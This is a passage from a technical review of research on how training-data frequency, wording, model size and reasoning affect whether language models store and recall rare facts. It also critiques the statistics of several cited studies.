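Jiang and colleagues argue that single counts do matter, but in the opposite direction. Their idea is that a model learns a pair more easily if the two names rarely appear apart. They expect NVIDIA's headquarters to be easier to learn than Apple's, because "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. Their measure adapts mutual information, a quantity from information theory that describes how much one thing reveals about another:

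I(*s*, *o*) = P(*s*, *o*) · log₂[P(*s*, *o*) / (P(*s*) · P(*o*))]

P(*s*) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(*o*) the share that mention the object, and P(*s*, *o*) the share that mention both. Suppose the subject and the object each appear in 10% of documents, always together. Then I is 0.1 × log₂(10), or 0.33. If they still appear together in 10% of documents, but the subject appears in 20% and the object in 40%, I falls to 0.1 × log₂(1.25), or 0.03, even though the co-occurrence count is the same.

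Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of I and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a score they call MI. They then adjust it for the number of parameters in the model, Φ:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂Φ)

To test these scores, they asked 24 models about 12,671 facts. Each question had 20 wordings, and each model answered every wording 20 times. They grouped facts with similar scores and fitted a straight line to the average accuracy of the groups. They did this once for all facts and once for the 20% with the lowest co-occurrence. The table gives R² for three of the larger models:

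| Model | Co-occurrence, all facts | SMI, all facts | Co-occurrence, rarest 20% | SMI, rarest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

SMI fitted better than co-occurrence for all 24 models, and its R² was above 0.7 for every model with more than a billion parameters. Its advantage was largest for rare facts, but part of that is expected because these facts differ little in co-occurrence.

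The adjustment for model size contributes almost nothing. If MI is 0.5, SMI is 0.486 for a model with 14 million parameters and 0.490 for one with 12 billion. For Pythia-12B, the adjustment raised R² from 0.853 to 0.856. The improvement over co-occurrence therefore comes from the single counts.

For individual facts, the improvement is much smaller than the table suggests. With Pythia-12B, the root-mean-square error in predicting a fact's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30 with co-occurrence and 0.27 with SMI. Both errors are large, since about three-quarters of the facts had an accuracy below 0.2. For the five smallest models, the error was slightly larger with SMI than with co-occurrence.

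Some of the facts also appear to be answerable without recall. Pythia-14M scored at least 80% on 598 facts and below 20% on all but seven of the others. A model this small is unlikely to have memorised these facts almost perfectly and nearly nothing else. The subjects' names may contain the answers, or the marking may have been too generous, since any answer that contained the expected name counted as correct.

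Jiang and colleagues illustrate their measure with pairs for which co-occurrence is misleading:

| Fact | Documents with the subject | Documents with both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | 398 | 172 | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of Estonia | 307 | 160 | 57.0% |
| Paris is located in Europe | 20.9 million | 3.8 million | 4.3% |
| The capital of Ohio is Columbus | 11.9 million | 1.2 million | 19.3% |

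These examples are less convincing than they look. A model could guess Estonia from the singer's name and Budapest from "Csepel", which is a district of the city. As Jiang and colleagues note, a model is more likely to complete "Paris is located in" with "France", which is also true but is scored as wrong. The formula also ranks the pairs in the wrong order. Paris and Europe share about 22,000 times as many documents as Csepel SC and Budapest. In a corpus of one billion documents, the value of I would still be thousands of times higher for Paris and Europe, even though the models did far worse on that question.

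The evidence favours counting subject-object pairs over counting subjects or objects alone. It is less clear whether the single counts add anything to the pair counts. Kandpal and colleagues found that the single counts made no difference for very rare pairs, while Jiang and colleagues found that they improved predictions, especially for rare facts. The two studies used different questions and different definitions of rare, so neither result refutes the other.

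### The order of the names

A pair count also ignores which name comes first. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether order matters, using relations that hold in both directions. For example, if Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. Both statements have the same pair count because the same documents mention both brothers.

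He and colleagues counted names in Dolma, the public training corpus of the OLMo models, and selected pairs in which one name was much more frequent than the other. They asked OLMo 2 32B yes-or-no questions in both directions. The table shows how often the model said "yes" to true facts when one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other fewer than 1,000 times:

| Relation | Frequent name first | Rare name first |
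|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twin town | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shared border | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The difference was statistically significant for every relation except shared borders, and it shrank as the rarer name became more common. For siblings, it fell from 11.1 points to 4.8 when the rarer name had 1,000 to 10,000 mentions, and to 0.7 when it had 10,000 to 100,000. When both names were frequent, order made no significant difference. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, whose training text is not public, showed a similar pattern.

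He and colleagues suggest that writers more often make the famous person the subject of a sentence, so the fact appears mostly in that order in the training corpus. This is plausible, but they did not count how often each order appears there.

A simpler explanation is that a model may say "yes" more readily when a question begins with a name it recognises, whether or not it knows the fact. The reported scores cover only true facts, so they can't separate this tendency from knowledge. The scoring makes the problem worse, because He and colleagues tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact and counted the fact as recognised if the model said "yes" to any of them. Asking about false siblings in both orders would help to test this explanation. If the model also said "yes" more often to "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named…" with an invented brother than when the names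 were swapped, the asymmetry would reflect a bias in its answers rather than in its memory.

### Different names for the same subject

The name a question uses for its subject can also determine whether a model answers correctly, as with David Guetta and his alias Jack Back. Nishida and colleagues first measured this on an extended version of PopQA by asking Pythia-12B each question twice, once with the subject's Wikipedia title and once with another name that redirects to the same article. In 23.7% of 14,489 pairs, the model answered one version correctly and the other incorrectly.

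Most of these changes were from correct to incorrect. The model answered correctly with the Wikipedia title in 7,106 pairs but failed with the other name in 2,821 of them (40%). It did better with the other name in only 608 pairs. A model can therefore fail a single question about a fact it has stored, and a correct answer under one name doesn't guarantee that it can use the fact under another.

Nishida and colleagues then built a larger set of questions and tested 13 models. Small changes in spelling, such as a missing accent or full stop, had the least effect. Aliases and abbreviations caused more failures, and initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult.

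If a model learned each name separately, accuracy should depend only on how often the name in the question appears in the training text. Nishida and colleagues compared this count with the total for all of the subject's names. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with the logarithm of the name's own count and 0.22 with that of the total. The two counts overlap, so they also calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one count predicts accuracy after allowing for the other:

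| Pythia-12B | Total for all names | The name in the question |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Questions with the Wikipedia title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Questions with another name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

For questions that used the Wikipedia title, the title's own count added nothing beyond the total count. This suggests that text about a person under one name helps the model answer questions that use another. But the balance differs between models. For OLMo 2 32B, when a question used a name other than the title, that name's own count mattered more (0.114) than the total count (0.065).

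All of these correlations are small, partly because they are measured on single questions and partly because the counts include only the subject, not the subject and answer together. Errors in the counts may also weaken the correlations. An entity linker probably misses unusual aliases more often than standard names, which would make a name's own count look less important than it is.

The form of a name in the training text also matters. Gottesman and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model was more accurate on facts whose subject and answer appeared together under their explicit names. A model may therefore learn less about Dante's birthplace from a passage that refers to him only as "he" than from one that names him, even if an index counts both as mentions.

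## Why does a model need to see a fact many times?

A single mention of a fact makes the right answer only slightly more probable, and much of that gain fades as the model trains on other text. The gains build up when mentions are frequent, but if they are rare, most of each gain may be gone before the next mention. Wording also matters, because a model that has seen a fact hundreds of times in one fixed sentence may complete that sentence correctly but fail to answer a question about the fact.

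### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of single exposures by adding invented facts to a model's training text. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars, so the facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training text. They then resumed training OLMo models from checkpoints that had already seen about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The new training text included 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times in identical wording, and 40 ten times in different wordings. Repeated passages came 100 steps apart, and each step updated the parameters once using about 4 million tokens.

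For each passage, Chang and colleagues wrote 15 incomplete sentences. Five came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine facts from several sentences. After every step, they recorded the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct ending. Equal gains on this scale multiply the probability by the same factor. If an ending starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each exposure doubles it, ten exposures bring it to about 10%, provided the model forgets nothing in between.

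In the experiment, the log-probability rose in the steps just after each exposure and then fell. The gain was largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that combined facts. OLMo-7B gained more from each exposure than OLMo-1B. But later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones, so a model doesn't learn facts faster as pretraining goes on. Chang and colleagues suggest that a larger corpus helps mainly because it repeats more facts often enough.

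To describe forgetting, they calculated the share of the gain that remained *t* steps after the last peak:

R(*t*) = [ℓ(*t*) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the correct ending, and "before" is the moment just before the first exposure. This share fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *t*:

R(*t*₂) ≈ R(*t*₁) − *a* · log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

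For OLMo-7B, *a* was between 0.14 and 0.26. If *a* is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting slows over time. Identical passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrased ones, but those gains mostly faded faster, and the two groups ended at a similar level.

### How far apart can the mentions be?

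If the straight line continues, the gain eventually falls to zero. For copied sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, Chang and colleagues estimate that this happens about 105 billion tokens after identical passages and 234 billion after paraphrased ones. A fact whose mentions are further apart than this would lose each gain before the next mention, however long training lasted. They call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold, and hypothesize that it explains why models fail on the long tail.

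A rough calculation shows how severe the effect could be. Suppose that *a* is 0.25, that every gain disappears after 100 billion tokens, and that the gains from separate exposures simply add up. The last column shows how much the model would retain just before the next mention, if one fresh exposure is worth 1:

| Interval between mentions | Mentions in 2 trillion tokens | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|
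| 100 billion tokens | 20 | 0 |
| 10 billion tokens | 200 | 0.9 |
| 1 billion tokens | 2,000 | 10.5 |

On these assumptions, a model would retain nothing of a fact mentioned 20 times at even intervals, and training longer with mentions at the same rate would not help.

The true threshold could be very different. Chang and colleagues followed the model for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, or 6 billion tokens, so the 105 billion figure comes from extending the line to about 17 times that distance. Their estimates for OLMo-7B range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the wording and the type of sentence. They also measured only probabilities and did not check when the model would produce the fact as an answer.

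The threshold also depends on the training setup. When Chang and colleagues cut the number of text sequences per step from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but they estimated that the effect would disappear entirely after about 3 billion tokens of further training, down from 105 billion. A model could therefore learn a rare fact in one training run and not in another, even with the same corpus.

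### When facts start to stick

The models in the injection experiment had already learned how to recall facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how this ability develops, using a synthetic task in which models learn facts about invented individuals. Learning went through three stages:

1. The model learns general statistics, such as which answers are common, without connecting them to individuals.
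2. Performance stays flat while the model forms the attention circuits that it needs for recall.
3. The model learns facts about particular individuals.

The flat stage lasted longer when there were more individuals to learn about. It was shorter when some individuals appeared much more often than others, but the model then took longer to learn about the rarest ones. The uneven distribution of real text may therefore help a model start recalling facts sooner but slow its learning of rare facts. Zucchet and colleagues also found that hallucinations appeared at the same time as knowledge, and that fine-tuning the model on new individuals (training it further on a smaller set of texts) quickly damaged what it had stored about the old ones.

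On real text, too, the effect of frequency takes time to appear. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tests OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the logarithm of a fact's frequency was only weakly correlated with the probability of a correct answer. By 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens, the correlation had reached 0.95, and it was still 0.93 after 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by 50,000 steps and hardly improved after that.

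An early plateau at 80% suggests that most of the English facts in this test were common enough to learn quickly, so it is weak evidence of when a model learns rare ones. In the same study, the document count that best separated recalled English facts from the rest was 108. A rule based on this threshold was right 82% of the time, barely better than predicting a correct answer every time, which would be right about 80% of the time. The threshold is therefore poor evidence for a minimum number of documents.

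Gottesman and colleagues tracked individual facts through the training of a 1-billion-parameter model, which made six passes over their annotated Wikipedia. Every 20,000 steps, they asked the model questions from PopQA. They counted a fact as learned if the model had failed on it at the previous check and now answered at least one question about it correctly, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. They compared these changes with how many passages mentioning both the subject and the answer the model had trained on since the last check.

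Facts mentioned more often were more likely to be learned, as expected, but they were also more likely to be forgotten. Overall, more facts were learned than forgotten, and the net gain was larger for frequent facts. Gottesman and colleagues write that they can't yet explain the higher rate of forgetting, which seems to conflict with the idea that frequent mentions protect a fact from being forgotten.

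Models may forget more frequent facts than rare ones partly because they know more of them to begin with. Suppose a model knows 60% of frequent facts and 5% of rare ones, and forgets a tenth of the known facts in each group between checks. It then forgets 6% of all frequent facts but only 0.5% of all rare ones, even though a known fact is equally likely to be forgotten in either group. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure forgetting as a share of the facts the model knew at the previous check. For some facts, the correct answer may also be almost tied with another as the model's top answer, so small shifts in probability make the fact appear learned at one check and forgotten at the next.

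### How much fits into a parameter?

Exposure also affects how efficiently a model stores facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of *n* options takes log₂(*n*) bits. They generated biographies of invented people, with details drawn at random, and trained models of the GPT-2 type on nothing else. Because they knew how many options there were for each detail, they could calculate exactly how much information a biography contains:

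| Detail | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no information because it follows from the employer.

The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when they saw each fact 100 times. These ratios held for models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, regardless of how many layers they had.

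For 20 million people, the details in the table come to about 950 million bits. The model must also learn which 20 million of the 160 million possible names are in use, which adds about 3 bits per person, or 60 million bits. The total is about 1 billion bits. A model would need roughly 500 million parameters to store this after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but twice as many after only 100 exposures.

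These ratios suggest that too few exposures, rather than a lack of space, are the more likely main reason why large models miss rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store at 2 bits each. BLOOM-176B has about 25 times as many parameters, yet it answered only a quarter of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents. However, the estimate leaves out the many facts on the web that are in neither Wikipedia nor textbooks.

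In these experiments, every fact in a training run had the same number of exposures. Real corpora mix common facts with rare ones, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that very rare facts can make others harder to learn. They trained models on a mixture in which an eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they tested. The rest were drawn from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of which the model never saw. After 100 exposures to each tested biography, the model stored a twentieth as much about the tested people as a model trained without the extra text. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored less than a model that had seen the tested biographies 100 times on their own.

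When the extra text described the same 1,000 people over and over, the model stored as much about the tested people as it did without that text, so the volume of extra text was not the problem. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography also helped, shrinking the drop in stored knowledge at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a website's name at the top of a page and recommend adding such names to pretraining text.

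*Cram Less to Fit More* (2026) reports that a model gets fewer facts right than its capacity would allow when the facts in its training data contain more information than it can hold. The shortfall grows when some facts are much more frequent than others. The paper proposes limiting the number of facts by removing some of the training data, using only the model's prediction errors to decide what to keep.

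A model's architecture also matters more when the model sees each fact fewer times. With 1,000 exposures, all the designs that Allen-Zhu and Li tested stored about 2 bits per parameter, even one with no MLP layers. With 100 exposures, the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and GPT-2 without MLP layers stored over 1.5 times less than the full version. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the weakness of LLaMA and Mistral to their gated MLP layers, which are harder to train. Similarly, most models trained on the same real text perform about equally well on high-frequency facts but differ notably on low-frequency ones. Comparing models only on high-frequency facts can therefore hide differences between architectures.

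### Why varied wording matters

A model can store a fact in a form that is almost useless for answering questions. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one biography per person repeated many times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the format, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly.

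Different versions of the same biography made a large difference:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order of sentences | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders of sentences | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers, similar to truth probes, to predict details such as a person's employer from the model's activations at several points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it. With five varied biographies per person, it was nearly always right immediately after the person's name.

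They argue that fixed text lets a model rely on the wrong cues. If a biography always gives the date of birth, the city and the university before the employer, the model can learn to predict the employer from all of those details together. It then lacks the cues it needs when a question gives only the name. When the order changes, only the name always comes first, so the model connects each detail to the name. The subject's vector can then supply the answer, as in the three steps of recall. Results for the single biographies support this explanation, since the model did best on dates of birth (33%), which always came directly after the name.

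Replacing pronouns with the full name also helped, probably because it puts the name next to every detail.

Fixed wording hurts recall less when the training text also contains questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even though each person had only one biography. The model also became much better at answering questions about people with one biography when a separate group of "celebrities" had varied biographies. Real web text contains both questions and many accounts of famous people, so a model trained on it should do better on a fact with a single wording than the model that scored 9.7%.

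Rare facts are probably still at a disadvantage because their wording varies less. Writers describe Dante in thousands of different ways, whereas all the pages that mention an obscure official may copy the same encyclopedia entry. Ten copies of one page have the same co-occurrence count as ten independent articles, but they are likely to be less useful to a model.

### When a relation becomes linear

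Frequency also affects the form in which a model computes an answer. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested when a model's step from subject to object becomes simple enough for a linear formula to imitate:

*o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*

*s* is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and *o* is the vector from which the model produces the object at the end. For each relation, such as a country's largest city, one matrix *W* and one vector *b* were calculated from eight examples. A good formula should also work for other subjects.

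They judged each formula mainly by its causality, the share of cases in which they could use it to change the model's answer for one subject to the answer for another. For example, they might edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model named the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet. They counted a causality above 90% as almost perfect linearity.

Across 24 relations in OLMo-7B, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together. Relations consistently became linear once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B, though some became linear with fewer. The larger models needed fewer exposures than OLMo-1B, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

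These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show that a single fact needs 1,000 mentions. A relation with an average of 1,000 can include many pairs that appear only a few times in the training text, and the formula may work for those too. The result is also a correlation, since Merullo and colleagues did not change the training text. Relations with high counts, such as those about countries, may differ from the others in ways besides frequency.

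The thresholds were the same early and late in training, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that old exposures have no lasting effect. If a pair appears 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens, its mentions are about 41 million tokens apart. If it takes 2 trillion tokens to reach 1,000 mentions, they are about 2 billion tokens apart, which gives the model far more time to forget between them. The rough calculation above would predict a much weaker result for the second pair. Either old exposures do have a lasting effect, or linearity is less sensitive to forgetting than the probability of a single answer.

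A relation can become linear before the model answers most questions about it correctly. At one point in training, the formula for matching foods to their countries had a causality of 65%, while the model's accuracy was 42%. Merullo and colleagues also found that examples the model got wrong worked as well for calculating the formula as examples it got right.

A model can also answer accurately when the linear formula works poorly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was only 44%, and the stars and constellations had appeared together 21 times on average. The model must have produced those answers in some way that the formula doesn't capture, and Merullo and colleagues leave open what it is. Such cases were exceptions, as accuracy and causality in the fully trained model differed by no more than 11 percentage points on average. Linearity is therefore a sign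 that a model has learned a relation well, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is correct, which matters for probes that read activations with a linear formula.

Merullo and colleagues also used the link in reverse, to estimate frequencies in training text that they treated as secret. They trained a program on OLMo-7B to predict an object's frequency from how well the formulas worked, and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. The formulas offered less of an advantage for subject-object pairs. Estimates for single facts could also be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the program predicted 5,826 mentions when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

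## Can larger models, reasoning or retrieval recover rare facts?

All three help. Larger models recall more rare facts, though recall improves slowly with size. Reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers, helps strong models produce facts they have stored but can't recall directly. Retrieval, which adds search results to the question, helps most with rare facts because the model no longer has to remember them, but a poor search result can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

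### The disagreement of 2022

The two groups that first measured how recall depends on frequency and popularity disagreed about model size. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM models of different sizes on questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.98). Extending that line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead.

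Neither number is a reliable forecast, because the largest BLOOM model has 1.76 × 10¹¹ parameters and the extrapolation extends either 5,700 times or 5.7 million times beyond that. The target is also demanding, because the people in the comparison could read the relevant Wikipedia text. Still, the extrapolation shows how slowly accuracy on rare facts rose as models grew.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that larger models did almost no better than smaller ones on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA. GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of them correctly, and GPT-3 davinci-003 answered 19%. On all of PopQA, the 20-billion-parameter model scored about 25% and GPT-3 about 35%, a gap of about 10 points compared with 3 on the least popular questions. The paper concludes that larger models are mainly better at remembering popular facts.

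These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. If GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, a common estimate, its 4-point lead over the smallest of the three models is just under 3 points for each tenfold increase in size. That is also a slow logarithmic rise, and with 4,000 questions the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison may understate the effect of size. The GPT-Neo models got 15 example questions with answers before each test question, while GPT-3 got none, to save money. Some of the correct answers were also probably guesses, and larger models may be little better at guessing.

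### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined model size and topic frequency in a single formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored how accurate and relevant the references were. The topics came in six groups of four, running from broad subjects such as education to narrow ones such as preventing school dropout in rural areas. This is the formula they fitted:

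quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀*P* + 0.46 · log₁₀*S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions. *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly literature, and is a proxy for the topic's frequency in the training text. As before, σ is the logistic function.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1,200,000 works, the two terms come to 1.34 and 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 gives −1.06, which σ converts to a quality of 0.26. The same calculation for a larger model and a rarer topic gives these predictions:

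| Topic | Works | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

According to the coefficients, a tenfold drop in the number of works lowers the sum by 0.46, and roughly doubling the number of parameters offsets this. A model needs about 41 billion parameters to reach a quality of 0.5 on climate change, but about 1.1 trillion on rural school dropout.

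Smith and colleagues explain the formula as a ratio of signal to noise:

1. A model stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent different facts must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.
2. Overlap creates noise when the model retrieves a fact. In a space with *N* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so 100 times as many dimensions reduce the overlap tenfold.
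3. Frequent facts have a stronger signal. The paper assumes that the signal grows as a power of frequency, *f*ᵇ.
4. The model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the noise, which depends on the ratio *f*ᵇ · √*N*.

The logarithm of this ratio is *b* · log *f* + ½ · log *N*. If the number of usable dimensions grows as a power of *P*, and frequency as a power of *S*, this becomes a weighted sum of log *P* and log *S*, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues could not check these assumptions separately. They chose σ because it is convenient and bounded, and they acknowledge that other explanations could also fit the data. The formula could therefore summarize the results well even if the account of noise is wrong.

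The formula was fitted to 3,661 references from 16 dense models, which use every parameter for every token and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency raised this to 60% (R² = 0.60). Much of the rest comes from other differences between models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 for quality and Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, averaged 0.05, although the formula gives both the same prediction.

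Citation counts also support the idea that larger models can recall rarer facts. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The main weakness is that *S* measures more than frequency. A model asked for ten references on climate change can name the ten most famous of 1.2 million works, whereas ten references on rural school dropout would be a large share of the few dozen available. The formula therefore describes how well models recall the best-known works on a topic, not how well they recall a fact that appears a given number of times. The study is also correlational and covers only English references.

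The largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The formula predicts 0.91 and 0.56, which is close for the common topic but too high for the rare one. They excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro from the 16 models used to fit the formula because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

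Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding explains only a small part of the difference. Both figures far exceed the size of the largest model in the study, and the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that even 50 trillion parameters might not be enough.

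### Estimating a model's size from what it recalls

If larger models recall more rare facts, recall can also be used to estimate the size of a model whose size is undisclosed. Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). The 90% prediction interval for a size estimate is about a factor of three in each direction, so a model estimated at 300 billion parameters probably has between 100 billion and 900 billion.

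For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41). This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, since a model can store a fact in parameters it uses for only a few questions.

Li also found no significant improvement in recall over time among models of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning benchmarks. A model can solve many mathematical problems with general methods, but those methods won't give it the year in which an obscure museum opened. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.33 percentage points a month, or about 8 points in two years, so the result doesn't exclude a modest improvement.

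Li's question selection probably makes the relationship with model size look stronger than it is, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. Models that refuse to answer also appear smaller than they are, so Li treats size estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

### Are rare facts missing or hard to retrieve?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, some models could recite biographies but not answer questions about the people in them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether the same thing happens in leading models. They built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages and gave 13 models two kinds of test:

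- **Storage.** The model sees the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, about 100 words long, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about the missing detail. The fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of these two tests.
- **Recall.** The model answers four questions without the passage. Two ask for the object and two ask for the subject. The fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four.

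A model attempted each test eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning off for the storage tests so that the model could not work out the missing detail step by step. They ran the recall tests both with and without reasoning.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. The table compares facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

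| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro therefore recalled about 60% of all the facts from the least-viewed pages (94.5% stored × 63.3% of stored facts recalled). If it had stored these facts as often as those from the most-viewed pages, it would have recalled only 63%. If it had instead recalled the facts it stored as reliably as those from the most-viewed pages, it would have recalled 80%. On these figures, failing to recall stored facts is a much larger problem than failing to store them.

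The definitions exaggerate the difference, though, because passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose the tests are independent, and a model has a 95% chance of passing each test on a popular fact and an 89% chance on a rare one. It would appear to store 99.8% of popular facts and 98.8% of rare ones, but to recall only 81% and 63%. The 6-point difference on each test would become a recall gap of about 19 points.

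This calculation shows an extreme case because it treats results as independent, when a model that passes one question about a fact will usually pass another. The strict rule also can't explain all the failures. When Calderon and colleagues counted only the two questions that asked for the object, GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had stored.

The passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to select details that couldn't be inferred from the text, but 100 words about an obscure official can still rule out most cities as a birthplace. The model may therefore have guessed some of the facts that were counted as stored.

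The results also cover only facts in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training text. They don't show that models have stored facts that appear once on an obscure website. Even on this test, missing facts are a serious problem for smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. The share of facts it had stored but could not recall grew over the same range, which suggests that size improves storage more than recall.

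Asking for the subject instead of the object also made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. But on multiple-choice questions, most models did at least as well when asked for the subject. This suggests that the models had stored a connection between the two names that they could recognise but not always use to produce an answer.

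### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning can help models even with simple factual questions, such as where a band played its first concert. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The difference fits the idea that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, though facts that a model failed to store may also be harder to infer.

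For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points on facts from the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points on those from the most-viewed ones, which reduced the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. Rare facts gained more because they had more room for improvement, but of the stored facts that the model couldn't recall directly, reasoning recovered a smaller share of the rare ones (55%) than of the popular ones (about 73%).

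Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They first tested whether the model simply benefits from more computation. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so writing more tokens before the answer gives the model more processing steps. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was equally long. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt:

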